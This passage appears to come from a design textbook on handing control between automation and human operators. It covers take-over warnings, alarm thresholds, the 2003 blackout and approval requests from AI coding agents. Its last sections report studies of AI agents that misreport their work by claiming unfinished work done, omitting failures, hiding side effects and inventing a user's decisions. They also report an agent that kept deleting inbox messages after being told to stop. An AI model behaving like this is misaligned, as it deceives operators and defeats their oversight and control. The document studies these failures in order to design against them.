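Information alone might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions for this failure. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX with a similar fault did switch off the electric trim, but they could not regain control, and all 157 people on board died.

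A manual should cover every function that can act by itself, whether or not the law requires it. For each function, it should state what triggers it, which sensors it depends on, what it does when those sensors are wrong, and how to stop it. The drone's entry for collision avoidance might read: "The drone backs away from objects closer than 1 metre. It uses one distance sensor. If the sensor is dirty, the drone may back away when nothing is there. To stop it, hold the red button." In training, operators should practise handling this failure together with the other alarms that accompany it.

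### How early to warn

An alert about an approaching limit has to leave the operator time to notice it, understand it and act, plus a margin. For the drone in a rising wind, the designer might allow:

| Step | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator looks up from a photograph of a crack | 20 seconds |
| Understand | She reads the wind and its trend, and decides to leave the girder | 40 seconds |
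| Act | She flies the drone clear | 30 seconds |
| Margin | She is slower than expected, or the wind rises faster | 30 seconds |

The lead time *T* is therefore two minutes. If the wind is rising at a rate *r*, the drone must warn her at

$$w_{\text{warn}} = w_{\text{limit}} - rT$$

If the limit is 12 metres per second and the speed rises by 1 metre per second each minute, a warning two minutes before the limit must come at 12 − 1 × 2 = 10 metres per second.

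If the wind rises twice as fast, a warning at 10 leaves only one minute, so the warning would have to come at 8. The designer could instead have the software divide the remaining distance to the limit by the rate of rise, and warn the operator when the result falls to two minutes. But a brief gust would then cause false alarms. If the wind jumped from 4 to 6 metres per second in ten seconds, the software would calculate that it will reach the limit in another 30 seconds. The software should therefore measure the rate over several minutes, and keep the fixed threshold of 10 in case the estimate is wrong.

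Sensor delays also affect when the warning must come. If the screen shows the average wind speed over the past minute, it reads about 0.5 metres per second low in this steadily rising wind, so the warning has to come when the screen shows 9.5 metres per second.

The warning times should come from simulator tests with busy operators, and they should suit slow operators as well as average ones. The designer should measure the total time from the alert until the drone is clear. Adding up the slowest time for each step will overestimate the total, because the operator who is slowest to notice the alert may not be the slowest to act.

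Some limits are reached without warning. A drone's radio can fail suddenly, for example, so the designer has to rely on what the drone does by itself when that happens.

### What experiments with automated cars found

Researchers have studied take-overs most thoroughly in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. On average, drivers first intervened, for example by braking or steering, 2.72 seconds after a take-over request or critical event, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

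Comparisons within the same studies show what changed the time:

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Device in the hand | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

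The time budget is the time between the request and the limit. The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. The slowest average take-over time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Measured take-over times partly reflect how urgent the situation seemed, so they aren't a direct measure of how long drivers need.

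People who take over quickly may not take over well. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster take-overs to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. It also links urgent requests to longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues linked urgency to shorter ones, so designers can't safely assume that a more urgent message will make people respond faster.

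*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) examined the quality and timing of takeovers in 51 experiments. Drivers took over less well if they had been doing another task, especially one that made the same demands on them as driving. The evidence that short time budgets made performance worse was weak.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed time budget for taking over suits every driver and situation. It proposes predicting each driver's take-over time and adding a buffer. In the experiments it tabulates, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average buffer of 6 seconds.

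That buffer is not firmly established. In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so those experiments don't show whether more time would have been better. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results would get worse again if the budget were far too long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, but they leave this for others to measure.

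The drone's designer shouldn't copy these times, because a driver who looks up can see the road, while the drone's operator may have to work out from a camera picture where the drone is and which way it is facing. The findings about busy hands, sound and practice are more likely to apply to the drone, and she can test them in the simulator.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding times for take-overs from systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour without further input from the driver. It covers their use on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where oncoming traffic is physically separated. The regulation calls a take-over request a "transition demand".

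The rules below come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. The fourth supplement to that series, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), deals with engine restarts and lane changes, not the timing of the demand.

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
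| Unplanned event, such as roadworks | Demand as soon as the system detects it |
| Failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Demand immediately on detection |
| Demand continues | Stronger demand after 4 seconds at the latest |
| Driver still hasn't responded | The car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began |
| Severe failure | The car may start to stop at once |

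For planned events, the rule requires the car to demand a takeover early enough that it can stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 361 metres in the 10 seconds allowed for a response. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. Unless the car slows down during the demand, it must therefore begin the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. A designer who allowed only the 2.72-second average from the experiments would have the car begin the demand 98 metres before the exit.

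During the demand to take over, the system must keep driving and suspend films and other activities on the car's own displays. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system hands over control only after confirming that he is attentive, for example by checking that he is looking at the road.

The United Nations rules also require the car to check beforehand that the driver could respond. It must treat him as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it finds him unavailable, it must warn him at once, and it must begin a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

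### What the request should say

A take-over request should tell the operator what has changed, what state the system is in and what she needs to do first. If the wind passes the limit, the drone might display: "Wind 13 m/s, over limit. Hovering 2 m from girder 7, motors at 95%. Fly back from the girder."

If the warning omitted the drone's present state, the operator might let go of the joystick to think, unaware that the drone has almost no power left to hold its position. With a request as short as "Take control", she would have to discover this herself. The alarm on Air France 447 likewise did not indicate why the autopilot had disconnected.

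The crew of the 747 over the Pacific needed a warning with all three parts, such as "Autopilot at roll limit, wheel 23 degrees left. Aircraft will roll right if you disconnect. Left rudder first." The captain could then have prepared for the roll before he took over.

Longer messages aren't necessarily better. Weaver and DeLucia found that the kinds of information researchers had given drivers during a take-over did not affect their performance. Most of those drivers could see the hazard through the windscreen, so the result may not apply to an operator in a van. The designer should still compare the full message with a shorter one. She should use a sound or vibration to get the operator's attention and put the details in the text.

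The drone must also make clear who is flying. It should keep hovering until the operator moves the joystick far enough to rule out an accidental touch, then confirm the change with a tone and the words "You have control".

If there is time, the system can offer a change of control instead of imposing it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested both approaches at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop computer, including tracking a target and managing fuel. When their estimated workload became too high or too low, the software either suggested that they hand over or take back a task, or made the change automatically.

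The pilots understood the situation better when the software suggested changes and let them decide than when it forced changes on them. On questions about the situation, scored from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.85 and 0.82 with suggestions and 0.70 and 0.57 with forced changes, depending on the display. With suggestions, they also spent less time checking the software's tasks, which the researchers took as a sign of trust.

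Vogl and colleagues also advise against using a fuller display by default. This display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a change, and they report that it raised the pilots' workload and made events harder for them to anticipate. Their averages don't fit this conclusion well. Scores for anticipating events were 0.72 and 0.54 with the fuller display and 0.21 and 0.36 without it, and the pilots' own ratings of their workload hardly differed. Until someone explains this mismatch, the report is weak evidence against showing operators more information.

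The experiment didn't include emergencies, and an operator can't usefully decline a take-over once the drone has passed its limit. But the result is a reason to warn early, while the operator can still choose whether to finish a row of photographs, as she can at 10 metres per second but not at 13.

### When nobody responds

The specification must say what the system does if the operator doesn't answer. For the drone in a steadily rising wind, the designer can reuse the times from the two-minute calculation:

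| Time since warning | Wind | What the drone does without a response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10.0 m/s | Shows the warning and vibrates the joystick |
| 20 seconds | 10.3 m/s | Adds a spoken warning |
| 50 seconds | 10.8 m/s | Announces "Backing away in 10 seconds" |
| 60 seconds | 11.0 m/s | Backs away from the girder |
| 90 seconds | 11.5 m/s | Hovers clear of the bridge |

The drone starts to move when the operator should have finished noticing and understanding the warning. It needs the same 30 seconds to fly clear that she would have needed, so the full margin remains before the wind reaches 12. If the drone waited until the limit, it would be backing away in wind it wasn't designed for.

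The designer must also specify what happens afterwards. A car under Regulation 157 switches on its hazard lights as it begins to stop. It must not drive off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the engine. The drone should likewise stay clear of the bridge until the operator gives a command, and land on the bank if the battery runs low.

But stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane is still a hazard, and a drone under the bridge deck may have nowhere to land but the river. Before a system enters a situation where it has no safe automatic response, it should make sure that the operator is ready to take over. The drone could wait at the edge of the deck until its operator confirms that she is watching and has the joystick in her hand.

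### Limits the system cannot detect

None of these warnings will appear if the drone miscalculates how close it is to its limits. If the wind sensor gets stuck on a reading of 4 metres per second, the software calculates that the limit is far away, and the operator gets no warning even though the display and the alert work as designed. Regulation 157 requires a car to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation, but a tester can check only those that somebody has thought of.

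A designer can't specify a warning for an event the system can't detect, but she can add a way to detect it. The drone's motor power is a rough second measure of the wind. If power stays above 60 per cent for ten seconds while the wind sensor shows less than 5 metres per second, a separate monitor could report: "Wind reading doesn't match motor power. Treat wind as above limit." The cause might be a damaged propeller instead of a jammed sensor, but the operator should move the drone away from the girder in either case.

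Such a monitor helps only if it doesn't fail together with what it checks. Suppose the wind warning misses 1 dangerous case in 100 and the monitor misses 1 in 20. Both fail in 1 case in 2,000 if the misses are independent, but in 1 case in 100 if whatever makes the warning miss a case also makes the monitor miss it. Air France 447 had three airspeed probes, and ice probably blocked them at about the same time. A second wind sensor of the same make on the same drone would have a similar weakness. A wind gauge on the river bank wouldn't ice up in the same way, but it can't measure the gusts behind a pier.

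The designer can also limit the harm a misjudgement can do. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but a disagreement is enough reason not to act. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. The drone's collision avoidance could have a similar cap, such as a single retreat of no more than 2 metres before it has to ask the operator.

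Another protection is to require evidence that conditions are inside the envelope, instead of waiting for evidence that they are outside. Before each span, the drone would need a recent wind reading, motor power consistent with that reading, and a type of surface it has been tested on. If any of these were missing, it would treat the span as outside its envelope and ask the operator. It would sometimes stop unnecessarily, and if that happened often, she might start approving every request without looking.

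The same rule suits an AI agent that searches photographs for cracks. A language model may describe a photograph of an unfamiliar coating as confidently as any other, so the developer shouldn't rely on the model to detect new coatings. The program that runs the agent can compare the bridge's maintenance record with a list of the coatings in the test set and hold back photographs of any coating that isn't on the list. The operator would then see "34 photographs not examined: coating not tested."

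The designer should test these protections by planting faults in the simulator. She can jam the wind sensor, block it gradually or feed it a believable false value, and count how often the monitor reports the problem before the drone reaches its limit. She should ask somebody who didn't design the monitor to choose some of the faults, because she is likely to test the failures she already had in mind.

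Every list will still leave out some hazards. A fishing line hanging from the bridge may be too thin for the distance sensor and the camera to detect, and the readings would seem normal until the line caught a propeller. The manual should tell the operator which kinds of object the drone can't detect, and the checklist should include looking for them before take-off.

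## Deciding when to interrupt and what silence means

Each monitor the designer adds to the drone can raise false alarms. If the event it is meant to detect is rare, most of its alarms will be false, even if it detects the event almost every time.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose the drone checks its motors' vibration once a minute for signs of a loose propeller. A propeller is loose in 1 of 1,000 checks. The detector raises an alarm in 99 per cent of those checks, but also in 5 per cent of the checks in which every propeller is tight. (The drone's figures in this section are invented.) These are the results of 100,000 checks:

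| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A propeller is loose | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| All propellers are tight | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 1.9 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

$$P(\text{loose} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a loose propeller from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent. But an operator who has read "detects 99% of loose propellers" in the manual may think each alarm is 99 per cent likely to be correct.

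### The threshold for interrupting

Whether a 1.9 per cent chance justifies an interruption depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *C<sub>FA</sub>* the cost of a false alarm and *C<sub>M</sub>* the cost of a miss. Interrupting costs (1 − *p*)*C<sub>FA</sub>* on average, and staying silent costs *pC<sub>M</sub>*. Interrupting is therefore cheaper when

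$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

For the drone, a false alarm costs £100, because the operator lands and checks the propellers for nothing. A miss costs £2,000, because the drone falls into the river. The threshold for interrupting her is therefore 100/2,100, or about 4.8 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of these alarms are real, so they should not interrupt her. Over 1,000 such alarms, interrupting would cost about £98,000 in wasted landings, while staying silent would cost about £39,000 in lost drones.

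The answer depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The same alarm should interrupt the operator if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad, as it would be if the drone could fall on people on a footpath.

The formula also assumes that every true alarm prevents the loss. If the operator acts on only half of them, the threshold rises to about 9.1 per cent.

### What to do with a weak alarm

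A better detector helps here mainly if it raises fewer false alarms. Even if it caught every loose propeller, just under 2 per cent of alarms would be true, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to below 2 would bring that share above the threshold. The designer can often do this by raising the vibration level that triggers the alarm, though the detector will then miss more loose propellers.

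She can also add a second check, such as a camera that looks for a wobbling propeller, and have the system interrupt only when both checks detect a fault. If the camera has the same error rates and its errors are independent, about 28 per cent of the remaining alarms are true, and the system misses 2 in 100 faults instead of 1. The gain will be smaller if the same gust can shake the motors and blur the camera picture.

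Or she can make the signal less intrusive. Glancing at an amber mark beside the motor reading costs the operator perhaps £5. The threshold for showing the mark is therefore 5/2,005, or about 0.25 per cent, so at 1.9 per cent, the alarm justifies the mark but not a sound.

### Compliance and reliance

False alarms also affect how operators treat later alarms. In 2004, Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means attending to other things when it doesn't. The drone's operator complies when she lands after a propeller alarm, and she relies on the detector when she studies photographs without looking at the vibration plot.

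Dixon and Wickens (2006) compared false alarms and misses in a study where people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with an automated aid. People handled system failures worse when the aid raised false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures. This fits the idea that people respond less to an aid that raises false alarms, and that they watch the gauges themselves when it misses failures, which leaves less time for flying and searching.

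Compliance and reliance aren't fully separate, however. In an experiment with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did, possibly because an operator who no longer believes the alarms has to keep checking the gauges whether or not an alarm sounds.

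A designer shouldn't aim for as much compliance as possible. By the threshold rule, an operator who ignores a 1.9 per cent alarm is acting sensibly. The danger is that she will also ignore a better alarm that sounds the same, or switch them all off. Norman cited a 1989 paper by Robert Sorkin with the title *Why are people turning off our alarms?*

### Likelihood alarms

Sorkin and two colleagues had proposed one remedy the year before, a "likelihood alarm display" that shows how probable the event is through the colour of a light or the wording of a synthetic voice. They tested it on people doing a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. They found that such displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their load.

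Later results are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots alerts about nearby air traffic and found no benefit from three alert levels over two. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people trusted a graded alarm more than an on-off alarm, complied with it more, and did better on both tasks with it. They did best when they could also check the raw data.

For the loose propeller, the two thresholds already give three grades:

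| Chance of a loose propeller | Signal | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | None | Carries on |
| 0.25 to 4.8% | Amber mark beside the motor reading | Looks at the vibration plot after the current photograph |
| Above 4.8% | Tone and "Propeller 3 may be loose: 28%" | Lands and checks the propellers |

The grades work only if the percentages are calibrated. Operators may also learn to ignore the amber mark if almost nothing follows it for months, and a short laboratory session can't reveal this. The designer should therefore count how many loose propellers would produce only an amber mark.

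### How many alarms an operator can handle

Even true alarms become a problem if there are too many. The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have the most explicit guidance. Under the 2016 edition of the American standard ISA-18.2, an average of about six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most that is manageable. Because a flood of alarms can occur even when the average is acceptable, the standard also sets a target of fewer than 1 per cent of ten-minute periods having more than ten alarms. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, likewise gives one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable rate in steady operation.

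These figures apply to alarms that require a timely response, so routine progress messages shouldn't be sent as alarms. The figures also cover only how many alarms there are, not whether they are true. The propeller detector raises about three alarms an hour, which is well within the guidance, although 98 per cent of them are false. An operator watching four such drones would be at the maximum of 12 an hour before any alarms about wind or batteries.

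Control rooms for electricity grids have had similar trouble. Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017) reported in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* that their alarms had been growing in number and complexity.

### The 2003 blackout

A control room can also fail because it has no alarms. On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes how operators at the utility FirstEnergy lost their alarms without knowing it.

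| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls shortly afterwards |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that has tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and passes the stalled software to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips after touching a tree |
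| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two lines trip |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff about the alarm problem |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line sets off the wider blackout |

The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, which would have been slow but might have found the lost lines. But they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order, and used their outdated picture of it to discount what callers told them. The operator who took the 14:32 report dismissed it as inaccurate or irrelevant.

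Other signs that the system was working were also false. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and nobody seems to have noticed. The failing servers automatically paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the operators. After the restart, the diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

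The regional coordinator, MISO, also had a silent failure. An analyst investigating a fault turned off the trigger that ran a key monitoring program every five minutes. He fixed the fault but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch. MISO also received indications of tripped equipment at FirstEnergy, but its operators missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each one concerned.

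Better alarms might not have prevented the blackout, because trees had grown too close to the lines and FirstEnergy had not trained its operators adequately for emergencies. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American organisation for grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. Still, FirstEnergy's system left operators exposed to such a failure, because it had no alarm for the loss of its alarms even though the software had failed before.

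### A regular sign of health

The drone's operator makes the same inference, a form of implicature, when she assumes that she would have heard about a loose propeller. She is nearly always right while the detector works, because the table shows only 1 loose propeller in 94,906 checks without an alarm. If the detector has stopped working, silence is no evidence either way, and the chance of a loose propeller is back to 1 in 1,000, about 95 times higher. Her screen looks the same whether or not the detector is working, as with the gust warning during a calm hover.

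An alarm system should therefore send a regular signal that it can still raise an alarm, and a separate device should alert the operator if the signal stops. Engineers often call this signal a heartbeat.

At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat signal from the server would have resumed at 15:08 while the alarm software was still frozen. The heartbeat should instead test the whole path by sending an artificial fault from the measurement to the operator's screen, labeled so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. The result has to reach the operator as well as the maintenance staff, because she must start watching the raw data if the test fails.

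How often to test an alarm system depends on how long its operators can safely go without alarms. If FirstEnergy had tested its system every five minutes and warned its operators after two failures, they would have known it was down by about 14:25, some 40 minutes before the first major line tripped.

The heartbeat can cause false alarms too. Suppose the drone sends one every second and the radio loses 1 per cent of them at random. A warning after each loss would interrupt the operator about 36 times an hour, but a warning after three losses in a row would do so less than once in 250 hours. Real radio losses tend to come in bunches, so the designer should measure them before choosing how many should trigger a warning. While heartbeats are arriving, the screen needs only an unobtrusive line such as "Propeller alarm tested 11:04".

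### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent that asks for approval before every command interrupts its operator as an alarm does, but its requests give no information about danger because it asks about harmless and harmful commands alike. More people now face such requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31 per cent of developers used AI agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59 per cent did.

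Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93 per cent, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

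A test with planted commands is better evidence. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal requests, and only 13.6 per cent of them rejected it. They rejected about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The company also published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The decline over a session still suggests that people pay less attention after repeated requests, although those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click.

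Developers' own accounts are similar. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said the same. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to report approving actions this way (70 per cent) than those who hadn't (43 per cent). The sample wasn't representative, but the results give little support to the idea that a warning in the manual would be enough.

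Some requests also omit information the operator needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Developers in the survey who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without a close look.

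The threshold rule can reduce the number of requests. Suppose an interruption costs the operator £1 of her time. If the crack-finding agent wrongly deletes the original photographs, a new flight costs £2,000, so it should ask before deleting them unless the chance of a mistake is below 0.05 per cent. If it wrongly renames a working copy, the repair costs £1, so it should ask before renaming only if a mistake is more likely than not.

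But fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money or deleting things, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who reviewed every action separately, but blocked overreach at a rate 20 percentage points lower. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, the users had approved 133 themselves. Overreach was too common in this experiment for rarity to explain the approvals. People may not have recognised the overreach, or they may have liked what the agent proposed.

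A program can use a second check to decide which actions deserve attention. Anthropic describes a fast filter that wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding a slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. That 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second check would raise the share of alarms that were correct from about 1 to about 17 per cent. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

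The agent shouldn't treat a run of approvals as permission for future actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The researchers point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. They also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, if the operator rejects one command to delete photographs, the agent might try to delete them with another.

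When an agent stops asking for permission, its operator may assume it has done nothing risky, even if she clicked "don't ask again" last week or the automated check has crashed. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission requests. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others would have few records to check afterwards.

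An operator also can't rely on telling the agent to ask first. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The program around the agent has to enforce the rule and hold the action if the check fails. Yan's software does this by sending the action to the user when its classifier breaks down or isn't confident.

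For the crack-finding agent, the screen could show "96 actions checked, 2 blocked, last check 11:04:12". If the checker stops responding, the program should pause the agent and interrupt the operator with "Safety check not running. Agent paused."

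## Getting truthful reports from AI agents about their own work

A line such as "96 actions checked, 2 blocked" comes from ordinary software that counts actions. An agent's report on the work itself usually comes from a language model, which composes it like any other text. A fuel gauge stuck at half full is broken, but a language model can write "All 40 welds inspected" when nothing has broken, because reports on 40 welds often end that way. (The drone's and its agent's figures in this section are invented.)

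The sentence is brief, clear and relevant, so an operator has no reason to doubt it. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that fluent interaction alone does not establish shared understanding. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent must report and find better evidence for each statement than the model's own wording.

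### What to report before, during and after a task

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list five questions that an agent should answer for its user. They based the list on their experience building agents and on earlier research, and offered it as a starting point. The table applies the questions to the agent that searches the drone's photographs for cracks.

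| Stage | Question | The agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What can the agent do? | "Can examine photographs. Cannot open the drone's video files." |
| Before | What is it about to do? | "Will examine 40 welds, then draft an email to the bridge's owner." |
| During | What is it doing now? | "Weld 23 of 40. Two files would not open." |
| After | Did it change anything else? | "Renamed 12 photographs." |
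| After | Did it achieve the goal? | "36 of 40 welds examined." |

A list of an AI agent's abilities can mislead if it leaves out the conditions under which they work. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves, and it plotted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user told only that ChatGPT could browse the web would have expected real data.

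A report needs a separate line for side effects because what it says about the goal can be true without mentioning them. In another of their examples, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better price. "Flight booked" would be accurate but would leave out the credit card.

Too many updates, like too many alarms, can make operators miss the important one. The crack-finding agent should therefore report the two unreadable files before the 36 it processed without problems.

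The last question is the hardest to answer. If an agent writes a 100-page literature review, checking whether it meets the user's needs takes a lot of work. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving the user an overview, a way to look into the details, and links to the original sources.

### Four kinds of misreport

An agent's final report can mislead its operator in several ways:

| Misreport | What the agent writes | What happened |
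|---|---|---|
| Work claimed as finished | "All 40 welds inspected" | It examined 36 |
| Failure left out | "Two possible cracks found" | Two files also failed to open |
| Side effect unmentioned | "Photographs sorted by weld" | It also deleted the blurred ones |
| Reason invented afterwards | "Skipped weld 17 because of scaffolding" | No photograph shows any scaffolding |

Work the agent claims to have checked belongs in the first row. An agent can leave out a failure without saying anything false, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can still change what people decide.

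Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a real session that combines several of these faults. A user had started a planning process in which a coding agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, so all sixteen questions came back marked as answered but with blank answers.

The agent didn't report the fault. After each blank, it named a choice that the user had supposedly made. It then saved these invented decisions in a file that later agents would treat as settled, and gave the user a summary of about a dozen of them. The user, who had seen no questions, was confused and asked where the answers had come from. The agent wrote that it had made them up.

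The harm was small because the agent's changes were easy to reverse. But the user caught the mistake only because the report was about the user's own choices, which the user remembered. The drone's operator can't check a report about what an agent did with 40 photographs from memory in the same way.

### How often agents misreport

The largest study of real use is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In about 23 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, it claimed that a feature, upload or test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

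That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how likely any one report is to be false. The method also misses false reports that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment.

Agents seldom corrected themselves unprompted. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds in which the logs show a resolution, the agent fixed the problem on its own in 3 per cent and after an objection in 91 per cent. The developer took over in the rest. Agents caught their own malformed commands more often, probably because the software returned an error immediately.

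Tang and colleagues also report that complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreports made up a growing share of them. The second trend is less certain than it looks, because the rise wasn't statistically significant when the researchers analysed agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line separately. Misreports were more common in the command-line group (27 per cent of episodes, against 20 per cent in the editor group), and that group grew over time, which could explain part of the increase.

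Transluce looked for misreports whether or not the user had complained. A language model read 8,600 sessions and compared the agent's claims with the record of what it had done. A second model then argued against each verdict of "severe", meaning that the false claim was blatant or had serious consequences. About 1.8 per cent of sessions contained a severe case. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false claims, so the true rate may be higher. Some of its sessions come from a collection that Tang and colleagues also used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

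The rate also depends on the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes often giving agents long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and suggests that this makes misbehaviour both more common and more visible. A bridge inspection shares some of these features, because the operator uses the agent to avoid looking at every photograph.

Developers publish their own evidence in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 draws on 886 internal sessions and describes a model that skipped checks that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. This second-hand account doesn't include how often this happened, but it suggests that greater ability doesn't remove the problem. There is also evidence of improvement. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary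 on another Anthropic card, finds that model considerably more honest, especially when it works as an agent.

A good result in such a test doesn't show that an agent will report truthfully on a new task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The drone's designer still needs to measure how often her agent misreports bridge photographs.

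### Training a model to admit its shortcuts

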